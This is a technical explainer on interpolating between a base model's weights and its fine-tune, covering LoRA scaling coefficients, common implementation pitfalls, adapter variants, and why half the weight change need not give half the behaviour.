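# Interpolating Between a Base Model and Its Fine-Tune to Scale an Adapter's Effect

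## Base models, fine-tunes and adapters

Interpolating between a base model and its fine-tune adjusts how strongly fine-tuning affects a neural network after the training has finished. Fine-tuning takes a working network, trains it further on a smaller and narrower set of examples, and produces a second set of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Interpolation subtracts the old weights from the new ones, multiplies the difference by a chosen number, and adds the result back to the old weights. A multiplier of one half puts every weight midway between its old and new values. The technique was developed in image processing and image classification, and later became a "slider" for artists using image generators. Researchers now use it to turn traits such as politeness or agreeableness up and down in language models. The interpolated weights can be calculated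 exactly, but most of the difficulty lies in finding out how the resulting model behaves, which requires testing.

### What fine-tuning changes

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a grid of weights, W. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers, using one row of W as the weights. For example, if W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and x is (1, 2), the outputs are 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and 0×1 + 3×2 = 6. A language model stacks many such layers, with grids thousands of numbers on a side, and puts non-linear operations between them so that the stack can compute things that no single matrix can.

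Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the training examples. Pretraining does this on a huge, general collection of text or images. Fine-tuning continues from there on a much narrower set of examples, such as a few thousand answers written in a courteous tone. The *base model* is the model that fine-tuning starts from, with weights W0, even if it had already been trained to follow instructions. The *fine-tune* is the resulting model, with weights W1. The *delta* is the difference between their weights, ΔW = W1 − W0. If fine-tuning changes the grid above into one with rows (3, 2) and (2, 5), the delta has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2).

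When fine-tuning can change every weight, the delta is as large as the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated that each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, occupies 350 gigabytes, and that a hundred copies, one per task, occupy about 35 terabytes.

### Low-rank adapters

The second row of the toy delta is twice the first. Multiplying the input (1, 2) by the delta adds the two entries to get 3, then outputs that sum and its double, (3, 6). The whole change depends on a single number, the sum, and a matrix with this property has rank 1. In general, the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move its output, and a 4096 × 4096 matrix can have any rank up to 4096.

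Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced at Microsoft, forces the delta to have a small rank from the outset. It belongs to the family of *adapters*, small sets of trained parameters that change a frozen base model. For each weight matrix it touches, LoRA adds two thin matrices. The matrix A squeezes the input down to r numbers, and the matrix B spreads those r numbers over the full width of the output. The layer then computes

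h = W0x + sBAx

so that ΔW = sBA. Here r is the rank of the adapter (strictly, an upper limit on the rank of the delta), and s is a fixed scale that the person training the adapter sets in advance, usually a constant called alpha divided by r. Training changes only A and B. The original W0 stays as it was.

In the toy example, A and B together hold four numbers, as many as the delta they replace, but wider matrices bring a saving. A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a typical size in a language model, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 entries. Their total of 131,072 is one 128th of the full matrix, or about 0.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues used an even lower rank, 4, on GPT-3 and adapted only two kinds of matrix in the attention blocks, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. This shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes,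 so a hundred adapted models took up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight changes needed for a new task have a low "intrinsic rank", so that a low-rank adapter can capture them. This isn't mathematically guaranteed, but they showed that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3 even where the full rank was 12,288. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives an intuition for why the hypothesis might hold. Post-training data are smaller and narrower than pretraining data, and it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what a model learned from a megabit or a gigabit of examples. The Lab calls LoRA the leading parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a practical guide based on the Lab's experiments, reports that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about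 67 per cent of the computation.

The two kinds of delta can differ even when they perform equally well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) decomposed the resulting weight matrices into their singular values (roughly, the strengths of the separate directions in which a matrix acts) and found very different structures. Much of the evidence on interpolation comes from scaling the deltas of full fine-tunes, so it applies only indirectly to adapters.

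Before training starts, A holds small random numbers and B holds only zeros. Their product BA is therefore zero, and the adapted model computes exactly what the base model computes. Setting both matrices to zero would have the same effect but would prevent training. The gradient for B, which determines how B changes, contains A as a factor, and the gradient for A contains B, so both gradients would stay at zero. With A random, B changes at the first step, and A can then change too. *BaLoRA* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian variant, still describes this as the usual starting point. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation page for the PEFT library of adapter methods, lists several other recipes that alter the base weights before training, including OLoRA and LoRA-GA. Switching off such an adapter without first restoring the weights leaves a model that differs from the original.

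### The interpolation coefficient

The operation itself fits on one line:

W(c) = W0 + cΔW

The interpolation coefficient c multiplies the finished delta. At c = 0 the model is the base, and at c = 1 it is the fine-tune. At c = 0.5 every weight is halfway between the two, which gives the toy grid rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1, 4). The same c ordinarily applies to every matrix the adapter changes. Using a c below 0 or above 1 is usually called extrapolation, because the resulting weights lie on the straight line through the two models but outside the segment between them.

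It is easy to confuse c with LoRA's own scale s, partly because software calls both of them "scale". The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, keeps them apart and gives the applied delta as

lora_scale × (lora_alpha / r) × BA

The user's lora_scale is c, and s is alpha divided by rank. An adapter trained with alpha 32 at rank 16 has s = 2, so at half strength the layer adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 times BA. Someone who replaced s with 0.5, instead of multiplying s by 0.5, would get a quarter of the trained delta and think it was half. Hugging Face's *LoRA* page for Diffusers, a library for image generators, uses the same convention as vLLM, where 0 gives the base weights alone and 1 gives the full adapter. An older edition of that page explicitly describes the values in between as interpolation between the two sets of weights.

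The coefficient c lets one training run yield a whole range of strengths, and each new strength requires only one multiplication. Otherwise, someone who wants a slightly more formal model, but does not know in advance how much more formal, would have to train several versions with different data or settings and compare them. If the adapter stays separate from the base model, c multiplies the adapter's contribution as the model runs, and can change during generation. One of Hugging Face's examples starts a character adapter at 1.5, lowers it to 0.7 over the first twenty steps of generating an image, and holds it at 0.2 for the rest.

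Keeping the adapter separate slows the model down somewhat. Adding cΔW to the base weights restores the original speed, but each new value of c requires a fresh merge. Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse High Rank Adapters*, found that switching to a new LoRA adapter took about 28 seconds on a desktop processor for a language model with seven billion weights. That delay is a nuisance on a phone, which was their concern, but negligible for a researcher testing the same model at ten strengths.

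### Where the method came from

Interpolating between a base model and its fine-tune predates LoRA. In *Deep Network Interpolation for Continuous Imagery Effect Transition*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2018) wanted to make the effects of image-processing networks continuously adjustable, because most such networks until then had produced one fixed result per picture. They took a network trained for one effect, fine-tuned it for a related effect, and interpolated all the parameters. In one example, the starting network enlarged photographs cleanly but too smoothly, while its fine-tune produced vivid detail with ugly artefacts. Some settings between the two kept much of the detail and lost many of the artefacts. Blending the two output pictures pixel by pixel did not achieve this, because the artefacts increased along with the detail.

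Wang and colleagues' explanation for why interpolation works is still useful. Two networks that start from separate random weights may learn many of the same filters (small patterns of weights that pick out features of an image) but store them in different positions, so averaging position by position mixes unrelated filters. A fine-tune keeps its base model's arrangement. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a network for light noise into networks for several heavier levels. Interpolating between the lightest and the heaviest produced filters that closely resembled those trained for the levels in between. However, they had to search for the matching coefficients, trying values in steps of 0.05 and keeping whichever restored the images best, and they called the analysis preliminary.

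Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) popularized the formula in its present form, which interpolates between a pretrained model and its fine-tune, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with those of a version fine-tuned to classify a particular set of images. Ordinary fine-tuning had reduced accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, but the averaged model often kept that accuracy. They found this surprising because averaging all the layers of two networks typically gives a result no better than random weights. Like Wang and colleagues, they suggested that it worked because the two models had a shared history.

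In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the delta over all of a model's weights a task vector. They showed that one could add it, negate it or combine it with the task vectors of other fine-tunes. For instance, subtracting the task vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic comments made the base model less toxic. They scaled the vector by a coefficient λ, and adding it to the base model with λ = 1 gives the fine-tune. They chose λ by testing candidates on held-out data, and did not claim that half the vector gives half the fine-tune's effect on the task.

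### Sliders for images

Most people now know the method from image generators. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained LoRA adapters for diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each adapter controls one attribute, such as a person's age or the weather. To build an age slider, the training compares the model's predictions for prompts that describe an older and a younger person, and teaches the adapter to shift the prediction for plain "person" along that difference. During use, the coefficient sets the size of the shift. Raising it makes the face older, and a negative value makes it younger. Earlier work had strengthened such an edit by retraining with a larger target shift, but Gandikota and colleagues report that scaling the finished adapter has the same effect without retraining.

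For their clearest measurement, they trained a slider on pairs of images that differed in eye size, ran it through its range, and measured the eye region with face-parsing software. The average area grew smoothly, by a factor of 2.75. Few results in this field show a physical quantity following the coefficient so directly, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Sliders built from image pairs are trained with the adapter applied in both directions, with a negative sign for one image and a positive sign for the other. The base model is therefore in the middle of a range whose two ends were both used in training. An ordinary adapter is trained only at c = 1, and its behaviour at any other value is a by-product of that training.

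The age slider also changed the gender or race of some people in the pictures. Gandikota and colleagues reduced this interference by including prompts that named the attributes to preserve. Their measure of interference, based on how many images changed in this way, was 0.10 with these prompts and 0.36 without them. Keeping the prompts but dropping the low-rank constraint gave 0.19, which suggests that the adapter's low rank helps to keep an edit narrow. When a slider was pushed far enough, the pictures lost coherence with the originals. The researchers widened the usable range by leaving the adapter off for the early steps of generation, when the layout of the picture takes shape.

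An adapter does not have to be low-rank for its effect to be scaled. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained adapters that change only one or two per cent of the individual weights, so the delta is sparse rather than low-rank. One of them learned a "blue fire" style from 54 pictures of subjects such as cars, dragons and castles. At c = 0 the generator draws its ordinary picture. Compared with the fine-tune itself, at c = 1, the flames are weaker at lower values and stronger at higher ones.

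They also scored the pictures with software that predicts how much people will like an image. An ordinary LoRA adapter trained on a painting style scored 24.7 at full strength and 31.3 at half strength, probably because full strength introduced visible faults, such as an elephant with extra tusks. The blue-fire LoRA scored 32.6 and 33.6, a difference within the spread of the scores. Halving the strength weakened the style, so a higher score doesn't indicate a stronger style.

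## Why multiplying the adapter gives a point between two weight sets

Averaging two models and scaling an adapter look like different operations. Averaging takes both full sets of weights and mixes them in the proportions 1 − c and c. Scaling takes the base and the adapter, and never needs the fine-tune's full weights. One line of algebra shows that the results are identical:

(1 − c)W0 + cW1 = W0 − cW0 + cW1 = W0 + c(W1 − W0) = W0 + cΔW

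For a LoRA adapter, ΔW = sBA, so the interpolated matrix is W0 + csBA. The derivation holds for a delta of any rank and for any c, including values outside the range 0 to 1. It applies to each weight matrix separately, and therefore to the whole model. However, c must multiply all of W1 − W0 and nothing else. An ordinary LoRA adapter meets this condition because it adds its delta to a frozen base, but several common variants do not.

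The same algebra can scale the effect of full fine-tuning. In *RE-Adapt*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) took three language models released in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and subtracted each model's pretrained weights from its instruction-tuned weights. They treated the difference as an adapter and multiplied it by a factor λ between 0 and 1, which plays the same role as c. They scaled it because adding an adapter at full strength gives it the same weight as the original parameters, although it was usually trained on far less data.

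### A worked example

Suppose the base is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves its two inputs unchanged. Its rank-1 adapter has B = (2, 1) as a column, A = (1, −1) as a row, and s = 1. Multiplying each entry of B by A gives the rows of the delta, (2, −2) and (1, −1). Adding the delta to the base gives the fine-tune, with rows (3, −2) and (1, 0).

Averaging the base and the fine-tune entry by entry gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and (0 − 2)/2 = −1 in the top row, and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 in the bottom row. Halving the delta gives rows (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5), and adding this to the identity gives the same matrix, with rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5).

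For the input x = (3, 1), A computes the difference between the two numbers, 2, and B turns it into a change of (4, 2). The base outputs (3, 1), the fine-tune outputs (7, 3), and the midpoint of their weights outputs (5, 2), halfway between those two outputs. For x = (1, 1), A computes 0, so the output is (1, 1) at every value of c. Raising c strengthens the layer's response to the difference without changing what A computes.

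This layer's output is halfway because all three versions received the same input. In a deep network, an adapted layer changes the inputs to later layers, so the whole model's behaviour is not necessarily halfway even though its weights are exactly halfway.

### The geometry of the path

One can treat a model's weights as the coordinates of a point. The toy base is then (1, 0, 0, 1), the fine-tune is (3, −2, 1, 0), and raising c from 0 to 1 moves the point along the straight line between them. The usual measure of distance is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the toy delta it is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √10, or about 3.16, and the midpoint is half as far from the base, at 1.58. In general, the distance from the base is |c| times the norm of the delta.

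Training rarely follows this line, because it takes many small steps whose direction keeps changing. The midpoint is therefore not the checkpoint from halfway through training, and training may never have come near it.

The singular value decomposition expresses the delta as a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value, and outputs the result along a direction in the output space. The toy delta has a single piece, with input direction (1, −1), output direction (2, 1) and singular value √10. Multiplying the delta by a positive c multiplies every singular value by c and leaves the directions unchanged. A negative c multiplies the singular values by |c| and reverses each piece's output. The rank stays the same unless c is 0, so a rank-16 adapter at c = 0.01 still changes the layer in 16 directions, but each change is 1%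 as large as at c = 1.

Scaling therefore cannot separate the wanted parts of a fine-tune from the unwanted ones. If one direction makes answers more polite and another makes them longer, c = 0.5 halves both directions. Fleshman and Van Durme also tried removing directions. They ranked the directions of each delta by their share of the variance (the squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squares) and kept the strongest until these accounted for at least half. The reduced adapter had up to five times fewer parameters and kept at least about 71 per cent of the original norm, since √0.5 is about 0.71. Scaling a delta by c = 0.5 keeps 50 per cent of the norm and leaves all its directions in their original proportions.

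These regularities hold for the delta but not for the full matrix W0 + cΔW. The toy base has singular values 1 and 1, and the fine-tune has 3.70 and 0.54. The midpoint has singular values 2.25 and 0.67, but they would be the averages, 2.35 and 0.77, if the full matrix behaved like the delta. The structural differences that Shuttleworth and colleagues found between fine-tuned matrices at full strength therefore need not shrink in proportion to c.

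### Where to put the coefficient

A LoRA file holds B, A and the settings that determine s, so there are several places to apply c. Multiplying s, B or A by c has the same effect, since each enters the product once. Multiplying both B and A by c does not:

(cB)(cA) = c²BA

Halving both matrices leaves a quarter of the delta. In the toy example, this gives rows (1.5, −0.5) and (0.25, 0.75) instead of the midpoint. Scaling the delta by c through both matrices requires multiplying each by √c, as *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of adapter methods, suggests. If c is negative, each is multiplied by √|c| and only one gets the minus sign.

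This mistake is hard to notice because c² equals c at both 0 and 1. A test at the endpoints therefore reproduces the base and the fine-tune, but the settings labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are really 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. An effect proportional to the weight change would seem to start slowly and then accelerate. Comparing one matrix at c = 0.5 with the average of the two endpoint matrices reveals the error.

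It's also easy to confuse c with s, because some programs take c as input and others take the total scale, cs, which replaces the value used in training. With alpha 128 and rank 64, the trained scale s is 2, so the midpoint needs a total scale of 1. Entering 0.5 as the total scale gives c = 0.25.

Even the formula for s varies. Hugging Face's PEFT documentation describes rank-stabilized LoRA, which divides alpha by the square root of the rank instead of the rank so that high-rank adapters train more stably. With alpha 128 and rank 64, the trained scale is 128/8 = 16, and a scale of 8 gives the midpoint. The table shows how widely the effect of the same entry can vary.

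| Alpha | Rank | Rule | Trained scale s | Total scale at the midpoint | c if the total scale is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | alpha/r | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 128 | 64 | alpha/r | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 8 | alpha/r | 4 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 128 | 64 | alpha/√r | 16 | 8 | 0.031 |

The settings with alpha 32 and rank 8, which give a trained scale of 4, come from Hu, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering*. They trained adapters to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings, then varied the total scale. One system based on the Qwen2.5-Omni model did best at a scale of 2, which is the midpoint between the base model and the fine-tune rather than double strength. It answered 61.05 per cent of the questions correctly at that scale, compared with 58.93 per cent at the trained scale and 55.38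 per cent without the adapter. For two systems based on another model, MOSS-Audio, the best non-zero scales were 0.5 and 1, or c = 0.125 and c = 0.25. Hu, Cao and Yang chose these scales on the same questions that they used to report the scores, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

Using a single total scale can also distort an adapter whose layers have different settings. PEFT lets users set alpha and rank for each layer, and one of its initialization methods, EVA, moves rank from some layers to others and by default adjusts their scales to match. Suppose alpha is 128 throughout, but one layer has rank 64 and another has rank 16, so their trained scales are 2 and 8. Setting both scales to 1 puts the layers at c = 0.5 and c = 0.125, so the model is no longer on the line between the base and the fine-tune. Multiplying each layer's trained scale by the same c keeps the model on that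 line.

### Interpolating between two fine-tunes

Some researchers train two fine-tunes in opposite directions and interpolate between those, which gives a different line. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on positive sentences from movie reviews and another copy on negative ones. Call the two sets of weights W+ and W−, and their deltas from the shared base Δ+ and Δ−. With t as the coefficient, the line between them is

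(1 − t)W− + tW+

At t = 0.5 this equals W0 + ½(Δ+ + Δ−). The midpoint is the base only if the two deltas are exact opposites, and nothing in separate training runs makes them so. Suppose the toy adapter is the positive delta, and the negative delta has rows (−2, 2) and (1, −1). The top rows of the two deltas are opposites and cancel when averaged, while the bottom rows are the same and stay at full strength, so the midpoint has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) instead of the identity. In the GPT-2 experiment, the part the deltas share would include the style of movie reviews, which both copies learned.

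Rofin and colleagues also tried a line centred on the base:

W0 + u(W+ − W−)

At u = 0 this is the base by construction. Subtracting one fine-tune from the other removes whatever they share, so the line generally passes through neither. In the toy example, u = 0.5 gives rows (3, −2) and (0, 1), whereas the positive fine-tune has rows (3, −2) and (1, 0). Moving the same distance along both lines requires u = t − ½. The paper's main text gives the conversion as 2t − 1, but the endpoint values in its footnote, −½ and ½, agree with t − ½.

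On neutral prompts, the two lines produced text of comparable positivity. Text from the base-centred line had better grammar scores and lower perplexity, meaning that a larger GPT-2 model predicted it better. Rofin and colleagues point out that the perplexity result is weak evidence of quality, because the larger model was a general one and the other line produced text closer to movie reviews.

A third formula contains both lines:

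W0 + aΔ+ + bΔ−

Setting a + b = 1 gives the line between the two fine-tunes, and a + b = 0 gives the line centred on the base. Ordinary interpolation between the base and one fine-tune sets b = 0. The two deltas need not be opposites. Fleshman and Van Durme, for example, combined an adapter trained on news articles or other reference texts with the delta from instruction tuning in this form, and found that 0.5 for each worked robustly across their models and datasets. That setting gives the midpoint between the two separate fine-tunes, which is also the midpoint between the base and a model with both deltas at full strength, because the diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints.

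The sliders that Gandikota and colleagues built from image pairs don't have the misplaced midpoint, because their two deltas are the same adapter with opposite signs.

### Averaging the factors of two adapters

Two LoRA adapters of the same rank have factors of the same shape, so it is tempting to average B with B and A with A. This does not average the deltas. With equal weights, and leaving out s, it gives

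½(B1 + B2) × ½(A1 + A2) = ¼(B1A1 + B2A2 + B1A2 + B2A1)

The average of the deltas is ½(B1A1 + B2A2). Averaging the A and B factors separately gives ¼(B1A1 + B2A2 + B1A2 + B2A1). This halves the contributions of B1A1 and B2A2 and adds two cross terms, which apply one adapter's B matrix to the output of the other's A matrix. Neither training run used these combinations.

Averaging B and A separately can erase the fine-tune entirely. The toy delta comes from B = (2, 1) and A = (1, −1), but B = (−2, −1) and A = (−1, 1) give the same delta because the minus signs cancel. Averaging the two Bs and the two As makes both factors zero, so two identical fine-tunes average to the unmodified base. Adapters of higher rank r have even more ways to factor the same delta, because inserting any invertible r × r matrix and its inverse between B and A can change both factors without changing their product.

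With weights t and 1 − t in place of equal halves, the error works out to

t(1 − t)(B1 − B2)(A1 − A2)

The error is zero at both endpoints and largest at the midpoint, so an endpoint test misses this mistake too. It is zero everywhere if the adapters share either factor. PEFT supports two methods that allow this. LoRA-FA freezes A and trains only B, so adapters that start from the same A keep it. MiCA, a variant meant for continued pretraining, takes B from the weakest singular directions of the base matrix and trains only A, so two MiCA adapters of equal rank on the same base have the same B.

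When adapters share neither factor, the safe method is to add their full products. One can do this without forming large matrices by placing B1 and B2 side by side, stacking A1 on top of A2, and multiplying one factor of each pair by that adapter's weight. The product of the combined factors is then the weighted sum of the deltas, with no cross terms. PEFT offers this as "cat", for concatenation. According to its documentation, the ranks add up, so merging many adapters may exhaust the memory.

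A related error can arise with a single adapter if its factors are interpolated between the first and last checkpoints. Before training, B is zero and A is a random matrix, A0. Interpolating to a fraction c of the way gives c²BA + c(1 − c)BA0, where A and B are now the trained factors. The first term scales the trained update by c² instead of c, and the second makes the adapter respond to random directions in the input.

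### Adapters that do more than add

Some adapters do not work by adding a matrix of fixed shape, and lowering their internal scale then takes the model off the straight line. DoRA, which stands for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, handles the length and direction of each vector of weights separately. A LoRA adapter changes the direction, and a separate trained number sets the length. If w is a vector of base weights, v is the LoRA part and m is the trained length, the new weights are

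m(w + v)/‖w + v‖

If w = (1, 0), v = (−1, 1) and m = 2, the fine-tuned weights are (0, 2), and the midpoint between them and the base weights is (0.5, 1). Halving v inside the formula instead gives about (1.41, 1.41), because dividing by the length undoes part of the scaling and m stays at its trained value. Setting v to zero gives (2, 0), twice the base weights.

The remedy is to compute the fine-tuned weights first and then subtract the base weights, which makes the identity hold exactly. Fleshman and Van Durme trained their new adapters with DoRA and scaled each one as a single matrix computed this way. However, the difference usually no longer has low rank, because changing the lengths alters the base weights themselves. A small adapter file may therefore become a large one.

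Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies the base matrix by a rotation, W1 = W0R. A rotation preserves the length of every vector, but a weighted average of two different rotations does not. For example, if W0 is the identity and R rotates the plane by 90 degrees, the midpoint of W0 and W1 rotates every vector by 45 degrees but also shrinks it by 29 per cent. If R rotates the plane by 180 degrees, the midpoint is the zero matrix, which maps every input to zero.

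A path that keeps to rotations has to curve. The version that Huang and colleagues studied builds the rotation from a matrix Q whose entries change sign when it is flipped across its diagonal:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

Shrinking Q reduces the rotation angle, and R remains a rotation throughout. Q is multiplied by the square root of the coefficient because the strength of a rotation is measured as one minus the cosine of its angle, which for small angles grows with the angle squared. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore halves the strength but leaves about 71 per cent of the angle. This differs from c = 0.5 on a straight line between the two weight sets, though straight-line interpolation is still possible by subtracting the two full matrices.

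A few adapters have no single set of fine-tuned weights to interpolate towards. Activated LoRA takes effect only once a certain phrase appears in the text, so the base model alone processes the earlier tokens. Arrow, which combines adapters, chooses a different mixture for each token. One can still scale the contributions of both kinds as the model runs, but no fixed matrix W(c) reproduces the result for every token, and the PEFT library does not support merging either kind into the base.

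### Bases that change

The identity also assumes that W0 is the model at c = 0. PiSSA, one of the initialization methods that alter the base before training, moves the strongest part of W0 into the adapter to be trained. Let B0A0 be that part, with s absorbed into the factors, and let Wres be the remainder. The base is then Wres + B0A0 and the fine-tune is Wres + BA, so the delta is BA − B0A0. Scaling only BA gives the fine-tune at c = 1, but at c = 0 it gives Wres, which is the base without its strongest part. At c = ½, the result differs from the true midpoint by the missing ½B0A0. PEFT has a function that converts BA − B0A0 into an ordinary LoRA adapter, which one can then scale as usual. The converted adapter can have rank as high as 2r because it is the difference of two rank-r matrices.

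Quantization raises a similar problem. To save memory, many people train adapters on a base with weights rounded to 4 bits. The line then runs from the rounded base to the rounded base plus the adapter. Attaching the adapter to the original, unrounded weights shifts both ends of the line by the same amount, so neither is quite the model used in training. LoftQ, an initialization method for rounded bases, starts the adapter with values that compensate for some of the rounding error, so lowering c weakens this correction along with the fine-tuning.

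Rounding again after a merge can also make the weights change in steps, rather than smoothly, as c increases. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.50 with a trained change of 0.08 becomes 0.54 at c = 0.5, which rounds back to 0.5, and 0.58 at c = 1, which rounds to 0.6. Keeping the adapter separate and at higher precision avoids this. Even the 16-bit formats common in language models round a merged weight slightly, so the identity, which is exact in algebra, holds on a computer only up to small rounding errors.

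### Parts of the model outside the adapter

Fine-tuning can change more than the matrices that LoRA adapts. PEFT can train the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, along with the adapter. According to its documentation, disabling the adapter then no longer restores the base model's output. PEFT can also train and save whole modules, such as a classifier's final layer, which assigns the categories, or the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Multiplying only sBA by c leaves all of these at their fine-tuned values. A bias that changed from b0 to b1 should instead be b0 + c(b1 − b0), and the same rule applies to every other trained part.

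Fine-tuning sometimes adds parts that the base model lacks, such as an embedding for a new token or a classifier for a new set of categories. These parts start from arbitrary values, and mixing those values back in makes the parts worse without restoring any old ability. People therefore usually keep the fine-tuned version of these parts at every c, so the model does not fully return to the base at c = 0.

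Some normalization layers can change during fine-tuning without a gradient update, which is easy to miss. Batch normalization, common in image networks, rescales the signals inside the network using a mean and a variance. During training, it keeps running averages of these statistics in buffers, separate from the trainable parameters. These averages can drift towards the new data even when the base weights are frozen. Most language models avoid this because their normalization layers compute the statistics they need from each input.

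Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, measured how much the buffers matter when interpolating object detectors, networks that draw boxes around the objects in a picture. They fully fine-tuned detectors, without adapters, on small, specialized collections such as pictures of damaged cars. Accuracy on the new task rose, but the detectors became worse at finding kinds of object outside the new categories. They measured this loss using coverage, the share of such objects that overlapped closely enough with at least one of a detector's 300 highest-ranked boxes. Then they moved the detectors a quarter of the way back towards their pretrained weights. Their coefficient runs from the fine-tune to the base, so their 0.25 is c = 0.75.

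They compared interpolating only the parameters of one detector, YOLOX, with interpolating its buffers as well. Interpolating the parameters alone recovered 6.28 points of coverage in one domain and 2.74 in the other. A box counted as close enough if its overlap with the object was at least half of the area the two covered together. Including the buffers recovered more; over five training runs in each domain, the buffers accounted for about 35 per cent of the total recovery on pictures of cars and about 55 per cent on pictures of tabletop objects. Interpolating both also scored 0.95 and 0.80 points higher on the new tasks than interpolating the parameters alone.

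The usual advice after averaging weights is to recompute the statistics on data from the new task. This is reasonable because the averaged network produces different signals from either original network, and averaging the original statistics may not describe those signals correctly. Bui and colleagues tried recomputing them with 185 training images. Accuracy on the new task was indistinguishable from the fuller interpolation's, but coverage was 3.48 points lower for tabletop objects and 2.24 points lower for cars. Restoring the pretrained statistics while keeping the fine-tuned parameters recovered most of the coverage but lowered accuracy by 14.5 points. They infer that the old statistics carry something specific to the pretraining data. They separated the effects of the statistics and the parameters on only one detector, so the exact contribution of each may differ on others.

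The midpoint, c = 0.5, was not a good setting even when the buffers were interpolated. Across the three detectors and two domains that Bui and colleagues swept, setting c to 0.75 lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points. Lowering c further reduced accuracy much more. YOLOX scored 79.98 on the tabletop task at c = 0.75, 66.61 at c = 0.5 and 24.18 at c = 0.25.

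## Why half the weight change need not give half the behaviour

The YOLOX detector's accuracy on the tabletop task fell about three times as far in the second of two equal steps back towards the base as it did in the first. A model's response to c can become nonlinear as signals pass through successive layers, as raw outputs become probabilities, as each word of an answer affects the next, or as the result is scored.

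### Layers in sequence

As in the earlier worked example, a single linear layer's output is a straight line in c for a fixed input x. Two adapted layers in sequence do not have this property. In the smallest possible case, each layer multiplies a single number by 1 in the base and by 2 in the fine-tune, so each delta is 1. For an input of 1, the pair outputs

(1 + c)(1 + c) = 1 + 2c + c²

This runs from 1 at the base to 4 at the fine-tune. At the midpoint it is 2.25 rather than 2.5, so half the weight change produces 42 per cent of the output change. The c² term appears because the second layer applies its own change to a signal that the first layer has already changed. Matrices behave in the same way. If the layers have base weights U and V and deltas ΔU and ΔV, the output is

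VUx + c(ΔV U + V ΔU)x + c²ΔV ΔU x

The last term is small when the weight changes are small. If each layer in the one-number example changes by 1 per cent instead of doubling, the midpoint gives 49.9 per cent of the output change. Adding layers moves the result further from half, and with thirty such layers in sequence the midpoint gives 46 per cent. Changes in different layers can also cancel each other at full strength but not at the midpoint. If the first layer's multiplier rises from 1 to 2 while the second's falls from 1 to 0.5, the output is 1 at both ends but 1.125 at the midpoint. Someone who tested only the base and the fine-tune would conclude that the adapter has no effect on this input.

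In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a squared term of this kind in language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. In a representative layer, the squared term was negligible, meaning that the layers' changes added up but hardly multiplied one another. Most of the change in the layer's output came from its input, which carried the accumulated effect of small adjustments in earlier layers.

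The non-linear operations between the matrices can also make the output change out of proportion to c. The activation function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If an adapter moves the number entering a ReLU from −3 at c = 0 to 1 at c = 1, the output stays at zero until c = 0.75, so half strength gives none of the change. If the adapter moves the number from 1 to −3, the output reaches zero at c = 0.25, so half strength gives the full change.

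Attention introduces another product, because an attention block scores each earlier token by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. If the adapter changes both vectors, the score contains a c² term even for a fixed input. The block then passes the scores through an exponential function, which sets how much of each token's information is mixed in.

Normalization layers limit the effect of large changes. Suppose the base's signal is (1, 0) and the adapter adds (0, 3c), where c is the interpolation coefficient. After rescaling to length 1, the second component is 0.83 at c = 0.5 and 0.95 at c = 1, so half the coefficient gives 88 per cent of the full change in that component.

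### When the straight-line approximation holds

A Taylor expansion puts all these effects into one formula. Fix an input, and let z(c) be one of the network's raw outputs. If z is smooth, then near the base

z(c) = z(0) + c g·Δ + ½c² ΔᵀHΔ + …

Here Δ is the list of weight changes. The gradient g gives the output's sensitivity to each weight of the base model, and the matrix H describes how those sensitivities change as the weights move. If the terms after g·Δ are negligible, halving the coefficient halves the output change.

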